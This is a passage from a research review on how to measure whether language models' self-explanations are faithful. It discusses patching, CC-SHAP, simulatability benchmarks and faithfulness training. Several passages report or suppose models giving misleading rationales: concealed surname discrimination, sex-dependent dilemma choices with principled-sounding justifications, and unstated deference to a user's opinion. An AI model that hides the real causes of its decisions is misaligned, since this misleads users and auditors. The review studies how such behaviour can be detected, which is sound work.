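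They tested Google's Gemma 2 models in three sizes, each in a base and a chat version, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The models always gave their explanations after their answers. These are the averages for ComVE, where the model had to recognise that a statement violates common sense. For word insertion, the figure is the share of explanations that passed.

| Model | Word insertion | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
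|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 17% | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| 2B, chat | 28% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 9B, base | 23% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 9B, chat | 78% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 27B, base | 24% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 27B, chat | 81% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

On the patching measure, the chat version scored higher than the base version for every model size and dataset. Yeo and colleagues suggest that base models may lack an internal understanding of what it means to explain their own decisions. The chat models also score higher on word insertion, but partly because a question counts as a pass when no insertion changes the answer. This happened on 10% to 70% of questions for the chat models, depending on the dataset and model.

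Yeo and colleagues prefer patching to SHAP because SHAP masks words in arbitrary combinations, which leaves texts unlike any the model has seen. The model's output for such a text may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the importance of the missing words. To support this, they edited illogical ComVE statements to make them logical, and checked whether each method gave the changed words more weight than the others. Patching did so in nearly 95% of cases, and SHAP did so far less consistently.

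The design of the comparison favours patching. The original and altered runs differ only because of the replaced words, so in the early layers the activations for all other words are nearly or exactly the same, and restoring them can have little effect. Patching was therefore almost bound to find the replaced words important. The worry about strange inputs is still reasonable, and Yeo and colleagues take it seriously in their method. Earlier users of patching had added random noise to the numbers that represent the input's words. In the smallest chat model, noise made the right and wrong answers about equally probable, as though the model could no longer do the task, while replacing words switched its answer cleanly.

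### What the internal tests assume

An internal test can only trace what differs between the two inputs. If researchers replace "terrible" with "wonderful", they learn how that word reaches the answer and the explanation. The director's name is the same in both versions, so the test doesn't reveal its effect, even if the name alone would have been enough to produce the label. Researchers would have to suspect the name before they could detect its effect, as with tests that change the input.

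The method also has practical restrictions. The replacement must have as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the original. The method gives no information about words that come before the replaced ones, because these models read from left to right. It also requires full access to the network, which companies rarely give for their strongest models.

A more basic assumption is that the same activity should drive a decision and a faithful report of it. The definition of faithfulness doesn't require this. A court reporter can describe a verdict accurately without having helped reach it, and one part of a network might record the reason for a decision while another part puts it into words. Dissimilar grids therefore aren't strong evidence that an explanation is false, although similar grids are evidence that the answer and explanation have common causes.

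Like CC-SHAP, the patching measure doesn't assess the meaning of the explanation. For the question "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" in Yeo and colleagues' data, both 27B models gave the answer "loving couple". The chat model's explanation was that a loving couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment, and it scored 0.56. The base model's explanation was that birth, the act of sex and adoption "are related to the parents, but loving couple best describes parents", and it scored 0.70. The base model's muddled explanation may have been more faithful, but the scores can't establish that, because nobody compared the content of either explanation with what the model computed.

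Yeo and colleagues also report that models with more plausible explanations, as rated by GPT-4o, tended to score higher on causal faithfulness. They warn that the sample is small. Larger models and chat models did better on both measures, so general ability could explain the correlation.

### Explanations with a known answer

Engineers check a thermometer by putting it in ice water, whose temperature they already know. To check a faithfulness test the same way, researchers would need one explanation they know to be faithful and another they know to be unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to produce such pairs by giving a model the reasons for its answers.

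One of Zaman and Srivastava's questions is "Is Rihanna a singer?" They make one copy of a model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation that Rihanna is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and the explanation that she is a lawyer is not, so a good measure should score the researcher explanation higher for that copy. They call the share of explanation pairs that a measure orders correctly its diagnosticity. Random ordering would give 0.50.

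In the main experiments, they changed the model's reasons by stating the new facts in its prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves. They used four tasks:

- Fact-checking has questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogies have the form "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". A model can get "France" because Paris is the capital or, if the researchers have moved the capital elsewhere, because it is a city there.
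- Counting asks, for instance, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if the model believes that countertops are fruit and grapes are furniture.
- Multi-step questions require several facts, one of which the researchers changed in two different ways without changing the answer.

Each cell below gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B.

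| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
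| Inserted mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Word insertion | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

These are poor results. The filler test orders 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly with one model but only 28% with Gemma, where reversing its verdicts would be more accurate. The paraphrase test is the most reliable. It scores slightly above 0.50 in all eight cells, but the difference is significant in only five. No measure was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, although with only 200 of them, a measure would need to get about 57% right to reach significance.

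The zeros are weaker evidence against the test than they appear. Zaman and Srivastava count a pair as correct only if the faithful explanation gets the strictly higher score, so a tie counts as a failure. Word insertion produces only a pass or a fail, and it fails an explanation for not mentioning the inserted word. The researchers wrote the explanations in advance and had no reason to mention a random adjective, so both explanations in a pair would always get the same result. The test probably could not distinguish them, which is different from scoring the unfaithful one higher.

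Ties also complicate another of their conclusions, that graded scores are better than yes-or-no verdicts. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler test scored 0.008 as a yes-or-no test and 0.824 when they used the change in the answer's probability. Some of this improvement may be real, but graded scores almost never tie. Replacing the yes-or-no verdicts with random decimals would also raise the score from near zero to 0.50.

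Zaman and Srivastava checked their answer key by measuring the probability the edited model assigned to each explanation. The faithful explanation should get the higher probability, and for fact-checking it nearly always did. For analogies, it did so less than half the time, perhaps because the model assigns low probability to claims such as "Paris isn't the capital of France". The highest figure in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma on analogies, therefore comes from the task with the least reliable answer key. On fact-checking, where the key is most reliable, CC-SHAP scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

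These pairs also differ from the cases an auditor faces. Every unfaithful explanation in the benchmark contradicts something the model has just been told. A measure can reject "Rihanna is a lawyer" just by detecting a conflict with the prompt, which describes her as a researcher, so even a test of pure self-consistency could do well. An auditor faces explanations like "She has no licence", which is true and consistent with the application but played no part in the decision. The benchmark contains no such pairs, so it is easier than a real audit would be, yet the measures still did badly.

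Experts could instead label which reasoning is faithful, as they did for *FaithCoT-Bench*. But they see only the text, so a measure that matched their labels perfectly might only detect reasoning that looks unfaithful.

In some tasks, the answer partly reveals how the model reached it. For example, if a model is asked how many letters are in the name of Australia's capital and answers six, it was probably thinking of Sydney, and an explanation that begins "The capital is Canberra" is probably unfaithful. The model could also have miscounted the letters in Canberra, which has eight, so researchers would need many such questions, designed so that different mistakes lead to different answers. This approach requires no editing or expert opinion, but it only works for tasks with a few identifiable steps, and people seldom suspect discrimination in those tasks.

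### What disagreement between tests proves

Parcalabescu and Frank treat the tests' widely different results as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. For example, GPT-2's chains of thought on e-SNLI all passed the paraphrase test and all failed the truncation test. If both tests are supposed to detect the same property, at least one of the two results is wrong for every chain of thought.

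The other possibility is that the tests detect different properties, with truncation, for example, testing causal faithfulness and word insertion testing explanatory faithfulness. In that case, the tests could disagree without any of them being faulty. The disagreement does mean that we can't call each result "the" faithfulness of a model, but it can't show that none of the tests measures any part of it.

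Disagreement between two measures is more informative when they have the same purpose. CC-SHAP and the patching measure both compare what drives the answer with what drives the explanation. For the smallest Gemma 2 base model on ComVE, CC-SHAP gives 0.82, close to the maximum, while patching gives −0.06. Yeo and colleagues also calculated a version of patching that adds up the effects across layers and compares only the words. It gave −0.06 as well, so the layers don't explain the gap. Either at least one of the measures is wrong about which words matter, or the gap comes from how they alter the input, in which case neither result is much evidence about the unaltered question.

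*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* studies disagreement between measures with a framework, FaithMATE, that trains a model to do better on one measure and then checks whether the others improve too. The researchers had a model write several chains of thought for each question and scored them with the chosen measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring one or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They did this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. The six measures were truncation, filler, inserted mistakes, paraphrase, unlearning and CC-SHAP, which they used only for evaluation because it was too slow to train on.

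Training on one of the four text-editing measures raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, training method and dataset. Training on unlearning raised the other scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The gains were small. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler measure raised the unlearning score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training on unlearning itself. Training on one text-editing measure raised the scores on the others less reliably, in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, compared with the 36 expected by chance on each dataset.

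These four tests are the ones that conflict, even though they closely resemble each other. The researchers conclude that the tests capture related but distinct properties, and mention inserted mistakes and paraphrase as a pair where gains on one don't consistently carry over to the other. The scoring rules suggest a reason. An inserted mistake should change the answer and a paraphrase shouldn't, so training that makes a model more or less likely to change its answer in general will tend to improve one score and lower the other.

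The same possibility makes the positive results harder to interpret. Sun presents FaithMATE as a way to examine how reliable the measures are, but two measures can rise together because they share a flaw. A model whose answers change more easily would score higher on the truncation, filler, inserted-mistake and unlearning tests without describing its reasoning any better. When the researchers read the trained models' output, they found that gains shared by several text-editing measures typically came with closer agreement between the reasoning and the final answer, as Parcalabescu and Frank would predict of tests that measure self-consistency. A useful control would be to apply edits that shouldn't matter, such as deleting an irrelevant sentence from the reasoning or making the model forget an unrelated fact, and check whether the trained models now change their answers after those too.

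## Measuring faithfulness by how well explanations predict behaviour

If the hospital model's explanation for rejecting an applicant is that she has no licence, the model should accept a similar applicant who has one. Anyone who reads the explanation can make this prediction and check it by submitting the second application, without examining the network. Some researchers therefore treat faithfulness as a form of simulatability, meaning that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.

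### From the same question to related ones

In forward simulation, people look at an input and predict what the model will output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) follows a common two-phase design, in which observers predict first without explanations and then with them. The improvement in their predictions measures how much the explanations helped.

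Label leakage can spoil this test, because an explanation such as "She can't work as a nurse" gives away the answer "reject" even if it says nothing true about how the model decided. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that controls for such leaks. One way to do this is to separate the explanations that reveal the answer from those that don't. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal it and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The overall gain is 31 points. Giving both groups equal weight reduces the gain to 17.5 points, and the separate results show that the explanations help only when they reveal the answer.

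Hase and colleagues used a model in place of a human observer and checked this substitution in two experiments with people. Most later work also uses model observers, because they can make thousands of predictions at low cost.

Even without leaks, testing whether an observer can predict an answer doesn't distinguish between two explanations that both support it. In Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark, "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" both imply that she isn't a singer, which probably explains why simulatability scored close to zero there. To tell the explanations apart, the observer would need a different question, such as whether Rihanna works in a courtroom.

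*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation led the observer to predict its behaviour incorrectly.

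Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision, which is how often the predictions an explanation implies are correct, and generality, which is how much of the model's behaviour it covers. They found that explanations from GPT-4 and other models had low precision, and that precision did not correlate with plausibility. In a hiring example from their conference slides, a model rejects a young woman with limited programming skills. The reason could be her skills or her sex. Only the first reason implies that the model would also reject a man with the same skills.

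The related question must not be too remote from the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The observer then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which no explanation about hummingbirds would reveal.

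### The gain from reading an explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) uses closer comparisons, with 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Five datasets contain real records about people, such as heart patients and bank customers, and a sixth contains synthetic records of employees who may leave their jobs. In these six, both cases in a pair come from the dataset and differ in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. The seventh contains generated dilemmas about self-driving cars that must kill one group of people or another.

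The model under study answers one case and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, sees that case, the answer and a second case, and predicts the first model's answer to the second case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Because the predictor sees the first answer both times, an explanation can't score well just by revealing that answer.

If *A* is the predictor's accuracy, averaged over five different predictors, the normalised gain is

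(*A* with explanation − *A* without) ÷ (1 − *A* without)

This is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations produce. It is 1 if they make every prediction correct, 0 if they leave accuracy unchanged, and negative if they lower it.

Suppose the hospital's model rejects an applicant with no licence, five years' experience and a local surname. Its explanation is that she has no licence, although her experience is sufficient. The predictor then considers five similar applicants.

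| Similar applicant | Model's answer | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, five years, local surname | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| No licence, ten years, local surname | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| No licence, four years, local surname | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| No licence, five years, foreign surname | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Licence, five years, foreign surname | Reject | Reject | Accept |

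The predictor is right three times out of five without the explanation and four times with it, so the normalised gain is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 50%. This is a good score, but in the last row, the one with the discrimination, the explanation changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

The researchers tested 18 models, and the explanations of all of them helped on average. These are five of the results.

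| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest gain) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest gain) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different attempts. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, but the actual gain was 35.6%. In the Qwen 3 family, the short explanations written for users improved predictions more than the full chains of thought, which were about five times as long. The researchers suggest that it may be harder for predictors to pick out what matters in a long text.

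The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%). In a smaller test on questions designed to bring out social bias, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. So the explanations helped least on the ethical and social questions, where people have the most reason to worry about a hidden motive.

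### Explanations borrowed from other models

Any sensible explanation might improve a predictor's accuracy, even one that has nothing to do with the model under study. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
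| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than other models' explanations did, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she was new to the company, and Claude stressed her low salary for her age and education. When the employee instead had a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five predictors got both results right when they saw each model's own explanation, and wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

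But the borrowed explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain. They aren't necessarily false, since models trained on similar text may decide for similar reasons. Even so, the main figures don't measure how well a model reports its own reasoning. The difference of about two to four points is better evidence of that.

Even this difference may have arisen because Claude's explanation revealed a general opinion about why people leave their jobs. Claude would apply it to the next employee whether or not that opinion had determined its first decision. A useful control would be to have each model write a paragraph about staff turnover in general and give the predictors that paragraph instead of the explanation.

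Explanations may also help by making predictors more cautious about expecting a change. When the model's answer stayed the same, the predictor Qwen 3 32B wrongly expected a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. The researchers treat this tendency to expect too many changes as a bias that explanations correct. But any argument for an answer, whatever its content, might persuade a predictor that the model will keep that answer.

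If so, predictors could have become worse at predicting real changes. Qwen 3 32B's overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If the answer really changed in 25% of the pairs, the drop in false alarms alone would have added 0.75 × 18.4, or 13.8 points, so accuracy on real changes must have fallen. The same is true for any share of real changes below about 35%. An auditor would want separate results for real changes, because she is looking for decisions that change with the surname.

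### Explanations that mislead every predictor

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The share of explanations that met this definition ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The term slightly overstates the finding, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation.

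Still, some cases are striking, such as a dilemma in which a car can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that a car should generally keep to its path rather than swerve into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also switched from continuing to swerving, after justifying its first choice with a principle against actively causing harm.

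The researchers also checked which features were most often involved in misleading explanations. In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. They infer that models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated, relevant features, and are not systematically hiding social bias.

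That result is weaker than it looks, because if race seldom affects a model's answers, changing it will seldom expose an unfaithful explanation, even if the model's explanations always omit race when it matters. One of the paper's examples may show such an omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000, and explained this mainly by her occupation, without mentioning race or marital status. It reversed its prediction for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. Since both race and marital status changed, the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

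### Training models to be predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as a training signal. In their main setting, a question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion about the answer, and the related question is the same without the cue. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers both versions.
2. An observer model reads the chain of thought for the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
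3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state openly how the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to make the observer's prediction correct.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the unsuccessful reasoning less probable.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. Hase and Potts write that its reasoning didn't mention the user's opinion, but the output they print does mention it, without saying that it affected the answer. After training, the model argued that the act was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. An observer can tell from this reasoning that the model would have answered yes without the user's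 opinion.

On natural language inference, the observer detected 87% of the answers that a cue had influenced, up from 12% before training. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to report being influenced by every cue. An observer that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The models' accuracy typically changed by no more than one or two points.

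Training may have changed how the model decides as well as how it reports its decisions. In the doughnut case, it now works out its own answer before deferring to the user, which it may not have done before. A monitor benefits either way, but the new reasoning isn't necessarily a better description of how the model produced its old answers.

The gains were much smaller, about two points, for ordinary related questions without planted cues. On two of the four main datasets, the observer improved just as much without seeing the reasoning, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict but its explanations had not become more informative. Training for such questions brought no improvement on MMLU.

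Training also carried over to new cues that favoured an answer, but barely to cues that argued against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A score combining detection and avoidance of false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for favourable cues, but only from 53% to 57% for unfavourable ones. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and ordinary related questions. The method seems to teach models to disclose particular kinds of influence, so a hospital would have to train for the ones it worries about.

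### What a correct prediction leaves open

Explanations based only on knowledge of the task can still help an observer predict a model's behaviour. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a language model explains the decisions of a separate classifier. On data about diabetes, credit and reoffending, an observer used each explanation to predict whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output, where guessing would score 0.50. Explanations from a language model with no tools for examining the classifier scored 0.74, higher than those from any system with such tools.

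The language model had evidently learned what usually matters in such data, and the classifiers had learned much the same. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. For the classifier predicting reoffending, that feature was the number of previous crimes, and after its removal the score of the language model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The language model's explanations had described the usual pattern, which the retrained classifier no longer followed.

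*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* partly allows for this by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, which reflects what the predictor already knows. But an explanation can still lead the predictor to use a fact about diabetes that it would otherwise have missed. The gain was largest on the diabetes data, which is also one of the three datasets on which Kim and colleagues found that general knowledge was enough.

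Jacovi and Goldberg warned against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with explanations. Predicting a model differs from doing its task well, because the observer has to anticipate the model's mistakes. Qwen 3 32B was right about only 31.8% of the breast cancer cases, so an observer who knew every patient's true outcome and expected the model to get it right would also have predicted the model correctly 31.8% of the time. The heat-map that marked punctuation whenever an answer was wrong would fail a test of prediction, since it gives no clue to what the model will answer next.

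Researchers still disagree about what simulatability measures. Hong and Roth use it to measure how useful explanations are. Sun likewise treats utility, meaning how well an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility.

An explanation can predict a model's decisions accurately while naming the wrong cause, which is one reason to distinguish predictive accuracy from faithfulness. Suppose a hospital's model rejects applicants with foreign surnames but explains that they live too far away. If nearly all applicants with foreign surnames live in one distant district, an observer who believes the explanation will predict almost every decision correctly. The observer would be wrong only about the few applicants who have a foreign surname and live nearby, or a local surname and live far away.

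Taking related cases from existing records makes this problem worse, because features that are correlated in life are also correlated in the records. The alternative is to change one concept at a time, as Matton and colleagues do, but this can produce impossible cases. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tried it, one result was a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. A model's answer about such a patient may reveal little about how it handles real cases.

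The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. With Qwen 3 32B as the predictor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%. The five predictors largely agreed on which models had the more helpful explanations, so the measure is better suited to comparing models than to measuring how faithful any one model is. The gain shrinks as the related cases become less similar to the original.

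Simulatability is most useful to people who work with the same system every day and need to know what it will do next. The recruiter who has checked 50 rejections wants to know whether the system will treat the next applicant the same way, and an explanation that improves her forecasts is valuable even if the cause it gives is wrong. She doesn't need an explanation to verify a single decision, because she can look up the licence.

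This measure is less useful to an auditor who is verifying the model's reasoning when the forbidden factor is rare. Suppose predictors correctly anticipate the model's decisions on 70% of related applications without explanations and 99% with them. The remaining 1% are all licensed applicants whom the model rejected because of their surnames. The normalised gain is 29 ÷ 30, or about 97%, although the explanations never disclose the discrimination.

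She could get a more relevant score by choosing the related cases herself, for example pairs of applications that differ only in the surname. But the model's two answers to each pair would already expose the discrimination, and the predictions would only show her whether someone could have foreseen it from the explanations.
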